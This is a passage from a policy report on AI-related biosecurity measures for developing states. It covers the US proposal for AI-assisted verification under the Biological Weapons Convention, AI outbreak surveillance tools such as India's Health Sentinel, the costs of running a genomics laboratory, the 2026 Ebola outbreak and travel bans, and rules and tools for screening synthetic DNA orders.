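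AI biosecurity measures would encounter plenty of groups like that. For years Russia has spread disinformation about US-supported biological laboratories in Ukraine, and in the BWC it wants states to report on their military laboratories abroad. Suppose a donor gave a health ministry an AI tool for spotting outbreaks and quietly passed the data to an intelligence agency. If this came out, people who already believed the worst about foreign laboratories could cite a real case, and trust in other donors' tools would fall too.

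The study doesn't show what happens when a health programme openly has a security purpose. Some people would presumably refuse it, and a ministry might too. But they would be refusing one programme whose purpose they knew, whereas in Pakistan the loss of trust spread to vaccination in general.

### The American verification proposal

The United States chose a very different frame in September 2025. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Just before this, he blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the passage took less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech. Trump then denounced the UN.

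It was a notable change for a country that had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001. But it was framed as enforcement, with other countries' laboratories as the problem. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that at the same General Assembly a US official, Michael Kratsios, rejected international management of AI in favour of "the independence and sovereignty of nations". A sceptical listener could conclude that the US would use its AI to inspect other countries while leaving that AI uninspected.

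The proposal was much softer by the time officials explained it in Geneva that December. The flyer for their lunchtime event, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), has "assurance" in its title, but its text still mentions enforcement. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested AI could help governments complete their voluntary BWC reports, flag worrying research, detect incidents early and improve DNA screening. He connected the screening to Article X, a link The Trench found hard to follow. He brought up verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. The panel also included someone from the renamed Department of War. The speakers sidestepped a question about how to maintain confidence in AI-assisted verification.

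Developing states said little in public about the AI system. The Trench describes the general response to the speech as silence, apart from a few commentaries. Russia praised the idea most loudly, calling it "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). In late November, China issued a policy paper that again called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. A few days later, India hosted a conference on the BWC titled "Strengthening Biosecurity for the Global South".

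Factors other than the word "enforce" help explain the silence. Washington submitted no working paper, so governments had nothing to accept or reject. The annual meeting where they might have responded lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda. CBW Events (2025) reported that the December event left many aspects unresolved, but described DiNanno's attendance as a sign of high-level attention.

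Governments were clearer about what verification should cover. In February 2026 the United States proposed that a future working group on verification concentrate on Articles I and II of the BWC, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, so that verification would also check whether states were sharing technology as they had promised. Others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. The dispute wasn't about an AI system, but it shows that an enforcement frame leaves out commitments such as technology sharing. In August the United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding". By the end of that week delegates had agreed on most of the remaining text about the working group's topics, after the Dutch facilitator borrowed language from Article I.

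A trusted AI system would face difficulties however it was framed. Guthrie asks whether governments would let it train on classified information that might leak, and whether anyone would accept its findings if they couldn't see how it reached them. Some experts doubt that verification can work at all, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. A developing state might also worry about the training data. According to Digital Watch's account of the February panel, one speaker claimed that language models trained mostly on Western data fail 20 to 30 percent of the biological safety benchmarks relevant to Southeast Asia. The figure needs better support, but a government could fairly ask whether the system would mistake unfamiliar research for suspicious research.

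Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, thinks the proposal could still be useful if other governments treat it as a political opening. He suggests shifting the emphasis from verification to Article X and voluntary reporting. The United States would help poorer countries get American AI tools for biomedical research and for preparing their BWC reports. This is a better offer than enforcement because it is closer to what developing states ask for. The tools could also help with missing reports, some of which may be due to staff shortages.

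He proposes presenting the plan to the Trump administration as a channel for exporting American AI and as "an evolution of the international order driven by American innovation". This creates a difficulty because officials in other capitals can also read the pitch, and some will see it as a plan to make their laboratories depend on American suppliers. A proposer usually needs one framing for its own government and another for the recipient, and should write both assuming that each side will read the other's.

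### One rule in two wordings

The rule that DNA suppliers must screen orders and customers could go into an agreement under a weapons frame:

> To prevent the acquisition of biological weapons, each state will require suppliers of synthetic DNA on its territory to screen every order and customer. It will report to the other parties on how it enforces this rule.

Or the proposer could combine preparedness with fair access:

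> To help laboratories obtain synthetic DNA for diagnostics, vaccines and outbreak response, and to keep it from anyone who would use it to cause disease, each state will require suppliers to screen every order and customer. The sponsoring governments will provide screening software and training. Suppliers will give refused customers a reason and a way to appeal.

Both versions require suppliers to screen, and the second also makes them explain refusals and offer an appeal. The weapons wording commits the proposer to having the same law at home, enforcing it against its own companies and publishing reports that others can criticise, but not to giving anyone money or software. India's demand for "equal and non-discriminatory" treatment in verification suggests that it would insist on those commitments. The proposer should expect someone to ask what happens to a state that doesn't comply.

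The second wording commits its sponsors to much more. They would need a budget that lasts beyond the first grant, because screening software needs updates for as long as the law is in force. They would also have to get private suppliers to explain why they refuse orders. Some suppliers will resist, and in a few cases a full explanation could show an attacker how to evade the check. Because the text promises to help laboratories obtain DNA, a health ministry could compare how long its orders took before and after the law and complain if they took longer. The opening sentence still states the security purpose, so a health official will read it before signing.

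A government that can't pay for the software or influence suppliers should use the first wording. Fewer ministries will welcome it, but the government will be able to do what it proposes.

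## Paying for disease surveillance and laboratories

Health ministries that like the pandemic frame will probably ask for money for surveillance and laboratories. AI has made part of this work much faster, mainly sorting early reports. Confirming and stopping an outbreak still require staff, supplies and transport, which someone has to keep paying for long after a donor has installed the software.

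### How AI-assisted surveillance works

India's National Centre for Disease Control has used a tool called Health Sentinel since April 2022. Pant, Grandhe and colleagues (2025) describe the tool step by step in *Health Sentinel*. Most of them worked at Wadhwani AI, which built it, so this is largely the developer's own account.

The software goes through about 375,000 online news articles a day and keeps those in 13 languages. It discards articles from foreign news sites, and a classifier then removes articles, such as tips for avoiding dengue, that don't report an actual event. The software translates the rest into English, and a language model extracts the disease, the place and the number of cases or deaths from each headline and summary. The software then groups reports of the same event, which leaves about 150 events a day. Experts at the centre check these against health data from the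 area before local agencies act on them.

Health workers then have to visit the area in person, look for more patients and take samples. The samples have to reach a laboratory with the right test before they spoil. If the laboratory can also sequence the pathogen's genome, software can compare it with earlier genomes to see whether cases are connected or a variant is new. The authorities then decide whom to isolate, treat or vaccinate.

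AI saves the most labour at the reading stage. In 2024 Health Sentinel, the NCDC's AI tool, found 96 percent of the events the centre published. The centre also published 150 percent more events than when people did all the scanning. Krishna (2025) reports in *NCDC’s AI tool helped issue over 5,000 alerts* that the tool may have cut manual work by 98 percent.

Reading outbreak reports faster would have helped only a little in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. According to Straight Arrow's *How Congo's latest Ebola outbreak unfolded*, the earliest known patients sought care in Ituri Province on 24 April. Officials told WHO about a cluster of unexplained deaths on 5 May, by which time at least 50 people had died. Ten days later a laboratory identified the cause as Bundibugyo, a rare species of Ebola. Software that picked up local rumours might have shortened the eleven days before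 WHO was told, but it could have done little about the ten days it took to identify the virus. The standard field tests target other species, so samples had to travel more than 600 miles to Kinshasa. WXXI News' *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that improper shipping degraded some of them.

Identifying the virus did not stop it either. NDTV's *Ebola Travel Restrictions On Uganda Should End, Says Africa CDC* reports that in July, health workers were following only about 8,500 of the nearly 97,000 contacts they should have been, according to the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency. Cullinan (2026), in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*, reports 11,114 confirmed cases and 5,433 deaths by mid-November. Armed men had burned down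 three health facilities in a single attack. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that surveillance was still failing and that much of the money for the response wasn't reaching frontline workers.

### What evaluations have found

Most of what surveillance picks up does not need a response. Of the 95,000 events that Health Sentinel had identified by 2025, India's experts shortlisted about 3,500 as potential outbreaks, or less than 4 percent. Many of the rest were duplicates, expected seasonal outbreaks or diseases always present in the area, rather than errors, but someone still had to look at them. People also need to check the details that language models extract. In a test on about 1,000 articles, the best model found at least one event in 92 percent of the relevant articles but extracted events exactly right only about 60 percent of the time. One common mistake was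 to read a count of new cases as a running total.

Systems that rely on people have many false alarms too. In Ghana, health workers verified 49 percent of 649 reports from trained volunteers who watched for illness in their communities, according to *Community-based surveillance advances the Global Health Security Agenda in Ghana*. *People-centred surveillance*, a review of similar systems, puts the share verified at 24 percent in Liberia and 11 percent in three districts of Côte d'Ivoire. Each country counted somewhat differently, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

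Checking so many reports can be expensive. Liberia's system covered nearly 40 percent of the population and supplied almost a third of all disease reports, but it cost the equivalent of 19 percent of government health spending, and evaluators judged it unsustainable in that form. Pant and colleagues do not report what Health Sentinel costs, but a poor country may not need it at first. Bangladesh hired a company whose staff read newspapers and watched television news, then emailed anything relevant to the national response team each day, according to *Low-Cost National Media-Based Surveillance System for Public Health Events, Bangladesh*.

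Africa CDC verifies a much higher share of signals, between 86 and 95 percent each year from 2020 to 2022, according to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC* (Mercy, Salyer and colleagues, 2024). Its analysts scan public sources with a WHO tool, discard duplicates and minor reports, and ask official sources about the rest. At most 13 people entered data for the whole continent. Because verification relies on official sources, though, the system is weakest where a government doesn't know about an outbreak or doesn't want to admit it.

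There is less evidence on how much warning these tools give. South Korea's health agency used the same WHO tool for five months in 2023 and found 425 events at home and abroad. It spotted eight of them an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*. That is a useful head start, but South Korea is a rich country with staff to spare, and WHO's listing is a late point to measure from. Pant and colleagues give no lead time for India.

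Dengue forecasts have a clearer record. *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* describes a model that used weather and other data to warn of bad dengue months a month ahead. On data from 2022, it caught 82 percent of these months, and 69 percent of its warnings were right. A month is long enough to buy tests and spray for mosquitoes. However, the model can learn from past seasons because dengue returns every year, and there would be no such record for a new pathogen, natural or engineered.

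A response can be slow even when the warning is early. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* found that health workers in a pastoralist area of Ethiopia verified most signals within 24 hours, but that assessing the risk and responding often took more than 48 hours because of insecurity and limited resources. Before choosing what to pay for, a donor could count the days in each of a country's last ten outbreaks before someone reported it, a laboratory confirmed it and a team arrived. If most of the delay came before the first report, software or community volunteers may help. If it came later, the health ministry probably needs tests, couriers or staff.

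### After the aid cuts

For years the United States paid for much of this in the DRC. Ana Budipo-Mbuyamba, who ran the health office there for the American aid agency USAID until 2023, told NPR that the agency trained health workers to store and ship samples, and once used humanitarian funds for a plane to transport some. The Trump administration then dismantled USAID. Funding for humanitarian groups, which often watch for outbreaks in conflict areas, fell from over $900 million in 2024 to $179 million in the administration's first year. The International Rescue Committee, one of these groups, cut its coverage in Ituri from five health zones to two.

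Kent and Hansler (2026), in *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*, report that the US administration withdrew its funding from WHO, made cuts at its own disease control agency, and was reducing health aid to the DRC and Uganda. A senior State Department official denied that any of this had hampered the US response, saying that no USAID person or programme in the region would have detected the outbreak.

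The cuts probably did cause some delay, since a group that had left three health zones could no longer report from them. It is impossible to say how much, because the virus was rare and Ituri was at war, so there would have been delays anyway, and because US agencies would not tell Straight Arrow how their surveillance programmes were now working.

Other funders provide much less than is needed. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, supports surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. Its first round, in 2023, gave $338 million to 37 countries, or about $9 million each. Africa CDC estimated in July 2026 that containing the Ebola outbreak alone would cost $1.4 billion, of which African countries had pledged about $110 million. WHO can offer tools and staff, but it depends heavily on voluntary contributions. In its *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions*,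 Africa CDC asks Washington to send more of its support directly to governments, while those governments pay a growing share themselves.

Health ministries have just watched their largest donor leave, so they will ask the next one what happens when its grant ends.

### A budget for one laboratory

*Genomics costing tool* (Marklewitz, Jaguparov and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of genome sequencing at three national laboratories. The one in a lower-middle-income African country would pay about $273,500 a year to sequence 600 COVID-19 samples, or $456 each. The budget below uses that figure and adds a $7,000 computer and an analyst, at a typical salary of $9,600, to review what the surveillance software flags. The computer price and salary come from *The rise of pathogen genomics in Africa*.

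| Item | Three-year grant | Unfunded each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents and consumables | $168,000 | $56,000 |
| Equipment maintenance and calibration | $442,800 | $147,600 |
| Everything else, such as staff, training, transport and quality control | $209,700 | $69,900 |
| Analyst for software alerts | $28,800 | $9,600 |
| Computer | $7,000 | Nothing until it needs replacing |
| **Total** | **$856,300** | **$283,100** |

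A donor starting from an empty room would also pay set-up costs of about $266,000. Adding these in full would count some equipment twice, because the annual figure already includes a share of its purchase price. The grant would therefore come to between $856,000 and $1.12 million. The budget leaves out inflation and the cost of running the AI software.

The small sequencer assumed in the African laboratory's figures starts at $1,999, less than 1 percent of the set-up cost. A donor could publicly hand over ten of them and still leave the ministry with nearly all of the bill.

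When the grant ends, the ministry can't save much by sequencing less, because equipment and staff cost much the same however many samples arrive. Halving the samples to 300 would save about $28,000 in reagents, a tenth of the annual bill. Cheaper reagents help a little. Houldcroft (2026), in *2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak*, cites an estimate for Burkina Faso that substitutes could cut the cost of preparing a sample from about £52 to £17, which would save £21,000 a year on 600 samples. The easiest large saving is to skip maintenance, but without it the machines eventually stop working.

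When sequencing increases to 5,000 samples a year, the cost per sample falls from $456 to $101, but the annual bill rises to about $505,000. A donor that talks only about cost per sample may lead the ministry to take on a bill it cannot pay.

The donor could instead taper its support, paying 75, 50 and then 25 percent of the running costs in years four to six. This would cost the donor about $425,000 more. The ministry would have three years to fit the laboratory into its own budget, and both sides would find out early if the ministry couldn't.

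### National or regional laboratories

The same figures suggest that countries could save money by sharing a laboratory. Eight countries that each sequenced 600 samples would spend about $2.2 million a year between them, while one regional laboratory could sequence all 4,800 for roughly $505,000, excluding transport. *Advancing pathogen genomics in resource-limited settings* concludes that countries with very little laboratory capacity will probably have no option for now but to send samples to better-equipped laboratories.

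However, flight cancellations during the outbreak made it hard to get the Congolese samples to Kinshasa, even though they did not have to cross a border. A regional centre would also depend on neighbours keeping their airports open to each other. A government may also worry that its samples will wait behind those of the host country. Countries could sensibly keep the common diagnostic tests close to patients and share the sequencing, with a written limit on how long the shared laboratory can take. They would still need money for couriers and cold boxes, which donors find less attractive than a new building.

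Regional centres can also train people. In UNIDIR's *Panelists Recommendations*, Trajano proposes centres of excellence that would teach scientists in the Global South to protect genomic data and AI-enabled laboratories from cyberattack. Such training might be the easiest part of a laboratory grant to combine with AI biosecurity measures, since the donor and the ministry both want the data kept safe.

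### Who holds the data

Surveillance data often leave the country that collected them because the software, the servers or the sequencing laboratory is abroad. The government may then learn about its own outbreak from a foreign scientist's paper, or lose its bargaining position in the talks on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Some donors also make health funding conditional on access to specimens and data.

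In the tests of Health Sentinel, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 61 percent of events exactly right, compared with 45 percent for the better of two small open models that a ministry could run on its own computers. All of these models are now old, so the gap may well have changed. Sending public news articles to an American company does little harm, but a ministry might accept lower accuracy to avoid sending it patient records.

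Africa CDC's system is a good example of local ownership. The agency chose free, open-source software that 48 African countries already used to manage health information. A South African organisation adapted it with initial funding from the African Union, trained the staff and handed over the hosting in November 2022. By the end of 2023, six countries had adopted their own versions. If a donor stopped supporting a system like this, its users would still have it.

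Keeping all data within a country also has a downside. A speaker at the February 2026 panel that Digital Watch covered claimed that incompatible standards and data hoarding in Southeast Asia had led to deaths during COVID-19. The speaker suggested that countries keep their own records in a common format and agree in advance on legal protection for sharing them in an emergency. These terms would be much easier to negotiate before an outbreak than during one.

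### When early detection brings a travel ban

Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The American ban covered eight countries, several of which had reported no Omicron cases, and lasted until the end of December. Dutch authorities later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to punishing the country for its advanced sequencing.

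The dispute returned in May 2026, when the United States responded to Ebola by barring most foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan. It said it needed time to assess the risk and set up screening, according to IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans*. In June, WHO's director-general called the restrictions on Uganda unnecessary and said the country was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). By late July, Uganda had gone three weeks without a new case, and the head of Africa CDC wrote to the US health secretary asking him to lift the ban for Uganda.

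Travel bans can also make an outbreak harder to control. Maxmen (2026), in *‘We Live With Fear’*, reports that bans and conflict disrupted supplies to the DRC, and that health workers lacked Ebola tests and protective gear. Africa CDC warns that bans push travellers onto unmonitored routes and discourage governments from being open about outbreaks. Uganda kept reporting, but the warning about openness is still plausible. It is hard to test because an outbreak that a government successfully hides leaves no record.

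Developing states impose restrictions as well. India, Kenya and Thailand were among the countries that tightened screening or entry rules in 2026. According to allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026), a traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Nigeria in October, and Uganda then barred transit by anyone who had been in the DRC. Any health minister would find it hard to promise that their country will never close its border.

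A donor therefore shouldn't promise this either, but it can reduce the harm that reporting does to a country. It could agree in advance to keep cargo flights open for medical supplies, set a date for reviewing any travel restriction, and release emergency money as soon as a country reports an outbreak. Without such an arrangement, a foreign ministry could reasonably object that better surveillance will mainly help other countries decide when to shut its citizens out.

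### Accusations of weapons work

In 2018 Russian officials alleged that the Lugar Center, a US-funded public health laboratory in Georgia, was a cover for biological weapons work. The American and Georgian governments denied it. That November Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the laboratory. Russia declined, and the experts who went reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes.

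Russia made similar claims about Ukraine after invading it in 2022. The US government replied that it had helped Ukrainian health and veterinary laboratories detect disease and store pathogens safely. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia then called a special meeting of BWC parties, which ended without agreement. It also asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it.

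No public evidence supports the allegations, but they were easy to make because the laboratories worked with dangerous pathogens and much of the American money came from the Department of Defense, through a programme that began by securing Soviet weapons. A government considering foreign money for a laboratory has to expect the same accusation, whatever the laboratory does. Civilian funding would remove one of the easier arguments for it.

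It would also help if ministries published a yearly list of each laboratory's funders, projects, the kinds of pathogens studied, any foreign staff and who owns the results. The list should leave out details that would help a thief, such as which freezer holds which strain. Ministries could also host visits, as Georgia did. These steps would give neighbouring governments and local journalists something to check claims about the laboratories against, though they won't convince a government that is lying. Russia kept repeating its claims about Georgia after the visit. The donor should publish its own list too, so that people can compare the two.

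### Whether it reduces the risk from AI

Disease surveillance could reduce the number of people who fall ill after a biological attack, but it doesn't stop anyone from using AI to design a pathogen or from ordering the DNA to make one. Trajano and colleagues argue that AI-assisted early warning could limit the effects of an attack. This is plausible, but they offer no trial or exercise that measures the benefit.

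The surveillance system's usefulness depends heavily on whether it can recognise unfamiliar pathogens. In the Ebola outbreak, the usual field tests could not detect the virus, even though it was natural and scientists had known about it since 2007. Someone using AI could deliberately design a pathogen that common tests miss. An attack with a familiar disease might also go unnoticed, because India's experts often set aside outbreaks that are normal for the place and season.

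Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so the laboratory does not have to guess what to look for. *Metagenomic pathogen sequencing in resource-scarce settings* puts the cost at roughly $10 to $100 a sample when a laboratory runs many at once, compared with as little as $1 for a rapid test for one disease. A health ministry with $100 to spend might sensibly prefer a hundred malaria tests. Poorer countries also often cannot afford to start and maintain a sequencing programme.

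Surveillance funding would mostly help against natural disease, and donors can say so openly. They can offer it as a real benefit in return for DNA screening or limits on AI models, but it can't replace those measures. A new laboratory can also add some risk if it stores dangerous pathogens without enough guards, training or working freezers.

If the donor also wants protection against engineered pathogens, it should pay for that separately instead of assuming that any laboratory will provide it. For example, it could fund metagenomic sequencing for ten patients a month who are seriously ill and test negative for the usual diseases. At $100 a sample, this would cost $12,000 a year, plus any extra equipment and staff the laboratory needed. The price per sample would probably be higher with so few samples, and the laboratory could easily miss the first cases of an attack. But it would have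 some chance of finding a pathogen that nobody had thought to test for.

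## Sharing screening tools and access to AI models

Synthesis screening takes place when someone orders DNA, earlier than disease surveillance, which becomes useful once people are ill. A donor can offer developing states screening software, but how much they would gain depends largely on whether they have companies that make DNA or only scientists who buy it.

### How a supplier checks an order

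A supplier's software compares each order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes these steps at companies like his own. He writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale. A competitor that skips the checks may get the sale instead.

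Software can clear most DNA orders without help, but some that aren't clearly a problem still need a trained person's judgement. These orders account for most of the cost of sequence screening, according to *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*. The cost of screening stays fairly constant while DNA gets cheaper, so it takes up a growing share of a supplier's expenses. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* puts the fall in the price of DNA since 2002 at more than a thousandfold.

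### Two free tools and an ISO standard

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security keeps a list of screening tools, some commercial and some free. IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, offers a free tool called the Common Mechanism that runs entirely on the supplier's own computers. SecureDNA, a Swiss organisation, screens orders online at no charge for suppliers anywhere, using a system designed to keep customers' orders private. SecureDNA also keeps the screening database up to date.

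A government that doesn't want foreigners handling its laboratories' orders might prefer IBBIS's Common Mechanism, which can run locally. But screening tools need regular updates to deal with AI-designed sequences, and IBBIS cannot guarantee that local users will install them. It admits this in a Manifund funding appeal, *Continued development of Commec, IBBIS's open source DNA screening tool*, and gives money as the main obstacle, since the project has to keep at least one developer. IBBIS had six months' funding for the person who helps suppliers adopt the tool. A donor planning to offer the Common Mechanism to twenty countries could sensibly start by paying the developer.

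Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that suppliers also need staff to connect the software to the ordering system, assess the orders it flags, protect clients' commercial secrets and keep records that an auditor can read.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included biosecurity screening in ISO 20688-2, its 2024 standard for making synthetic genes. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning American policy with ISO standards. A supplier in Vietnam might then be able to show foreign buyers one certificate instead of answering a different questionnaire from each. National standards bodies vote on ISO standards, so developing states have more say in them than in an American rule, provided they can spare someone to follow the committee's work.

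### The rules in late 2026

The United States issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify. It must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with software that the US standards agency, NIST, has verified, and it must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and go without it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

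Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States receives no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking for a screening law, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. They have some interest in the outcome, since such a law would put the work on DNA suppliers rather than on their own companies.

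*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new US rules on synthetic DNA, says that biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many that laboratories already own.

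It isn't clear whether the policy applies to a laboratory in Nairobi that receives American money through a US university. NTI says it covers subrecipients of federal funds, but Gronvall says it takes effect only within the United States. African universities with American partners should get an answer before October 2027.

The reporting rules could also cause trouble abroad. Verified screening software will send flagged orders directly to US authorities such as the FBI. If a supplier in Bangladesh adopted that software to win American customers, its government would want to know whether the FBI would also hear about orders from Bangladeshi laboratories.

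Elsewhere the rules are looser or unfinished:

- **European Union.** The Commission has proposed a Biotech Act with screening and reporting duties for high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. One reason for the proposal, in the text that the Council of the EU has published, is that national screening rules differ or don't exist.
- **United Kingdom.** The government relies on guidance for both suppliers and users. UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* aims to prevent misuse while "enabling and championing legitimate use".
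- **China.** About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which wants screening on the agenda of the two countries' AI talks. China's 2021 biosecurity law has buyers register certain equipment and biological agents, but it is a general law and doesn't set out how suppliers should screen DNA orders.
- **India.** Rules from 1989 cover genetic engineering and dangerous organisms. Hindustan Times doubts that they deal with DNA orders and buyers specifically enough for anyone to audit compliance.

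Most other countries have no screening rule. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. When poorer countries lack rules, they write, it is usually because their governments haven't yet taken up the subject, and few have actively opposed it. This is encouraging for anyone offering these countries help with screening, though some of the researchers work for IBBIS and SecureDNA and might be expected to be hopeful.

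### Who gains from a free tool

A state with its own DNA suppliers can gain quite a lot. Its companies get screening software they would otherwise have to buy or build, and certification would let them sell to American grantees. Mehta and Hopkins think companies' desire to sell in the US could spread screening abroad without multilateral diplomacy. That would suit a large company in India or China, but a small one may find certification too expensive, and its government will have had no part in writing the rules.

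Hindustan Times suggests that India could draw on its experience of building cheap public systems for digital identity and payments to start a business helping small suppliers and laboratories run the free tools properly, at home and across the Global South. They would get practical support, an independent check that the screening works, and a number to call when an order is on hold. For the scheme to work, India would first have to persuade foreign regulators to accept its checks. Neighbouring countries might also be reluctant to depend on India instead of the United States.

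A country that imports all its synthetic DNA has no domestic supplier to use the screening software. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* reports that much of the African market relies on suppliers outside the region, and that oversight often depends on those companies' own policies. A donor that gave an African ministry a free copy of the software would not help scientists whose orders these companies delay.

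Importing states would still benefit if screening prevented an attack, because an outbreak could spread to them from anywhere. Their public laboratories could also agree, across several countries, to buy only from suppliers that screen, explain refusals and review held orders by a deadline. Suppliers would have more reason to accept these terms if many laboratories asked for them together.

Nobody seems to have published figures on refused or delayed orders broken down by the customer's country, so we cannot tell whether a scientist in Accra waits longer than one in Boston. *Screening State of Play*, an interview study, covers suppliers' practices, and its sample would also be a poor guide to customers' experience. Of the 56 suppliers and other organisations contacted, 18 took part. Fourteen of those 18 belonged to the same industry consortium, and only six had their headquarters outside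 the United States.

Orders from developing states are probably held or refused more often, and take longer to clear, than orders from rich countries. A reviewer in California will recognise a well-known American university at once, but may struggle to confirm that a two-year-old institute in Malawi exists, especially if its staff use personal email accounts. Some orders also need an export licence. Suppliers could easily check whether regions differ, since they already have to keep records of flagged orders. They could publish the number of orders held and refused and the median wait for each region.

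Publishing figures for each company could undermine one of the goals of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security. Its goals for 2030 include keeping bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppliers could avoid this problem by pooling their data and publishing only regional totals. The pooled figures would also help to check progress on another of the charity's goals, that honest customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

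### Staff time for a small supplier

Suppose a company in a middle-income country receives 5,000 orders a year and installs a free screening tool. The table estimates how much work its staff would have to do under lighter and heavier assumptions. None of the inputs are measurements.

| Assumption | Lighter load | Heavier load |
|---|---|---|
| Orders flagged | 2 percent (100) | 5 percent (250) |
| First review of a flagged order | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
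| Flagged orders that need a further 4 hours of enquiries | 10 percent (10) | 20 percent (50) |
| New customers to check | 500, at 20 minutes each | 1,000, at 30 minutes each |
| Updates, records and audits | 8 hours a month | 16 hours a month |
| **Total staff time a year** | **353 hours** | **1,142 hours** |

The share of orders flagged is especially uncertain. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the Common Mechanism had a false positive rate below 2 percent in IBBIS's own tests. But one order can contain many sequences, so the share of orders that need attention could be higher.

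If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, screening would take between a fifth and two-thirds of one person's time. At the $9,600 salary in the laboratory budget above, that time would cost about $2,000 to $6,400 a year, or 40 cents to $1.29 an order. Someone qualified to judge ambiguous sequences might well earn more, but even at three times the salary, a donor could cover the cost.

Delays may be harder to fix. If the company has only one trained reviewer and she is on leave, a flagged order will sit until she gets back. The company therefore needs two people who can do the job, even if there isn't enough work to fill one person's time.

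In both columns, checking new customers takes more time than reviewing flagged orders. If a shared register of genuine laboratories halved the time spent checking customers, the company would save 83 or 250 hours a year, depending on the column. Halving the number of flagged orders would save 45 or 225. A donor who pays only for better software could therefore miss the larger saving. The register would also help importing countries.

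### Terms that would make the offer worth having

| Term | What the agreement could promise | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two reviewers at each supplier, with a refresher course every year | Fees, travel and replacing staff who leave |
| Local hosting | A copy of the service in the country or region, which sends flagged orders to the national authority first | More places where someone could steal the hazard data |
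| Shared control of updates | Advance notice, a test copy for the region's engineers and a vote on routine changes | Slower routine updates |
| Recognition of institutions | A register of laboratories that suppliers accept as genuine | Yearly checks, and pressure to list unsuitable institutions |
| Reasons for refusal | A standard reason within five working days | Some help to a dishonest customer if the reason is too detailed |
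| Appeal | A second reviewer, and a decision within ten working days, or two during an outbreak | Staff who can respond quickly |

Local hosting partly conflicts with shared control of updates, because a regional centre that can delay an update may leave a known gap open for weeks. The agreement could let urgent security updates take effect immediately, with the regional engineers reviewing them afterwards. Routine changes, such as new software features, could wait for a vote. Governments will also want a say in what counts as dangerous, which is a larger question than who runs the server.

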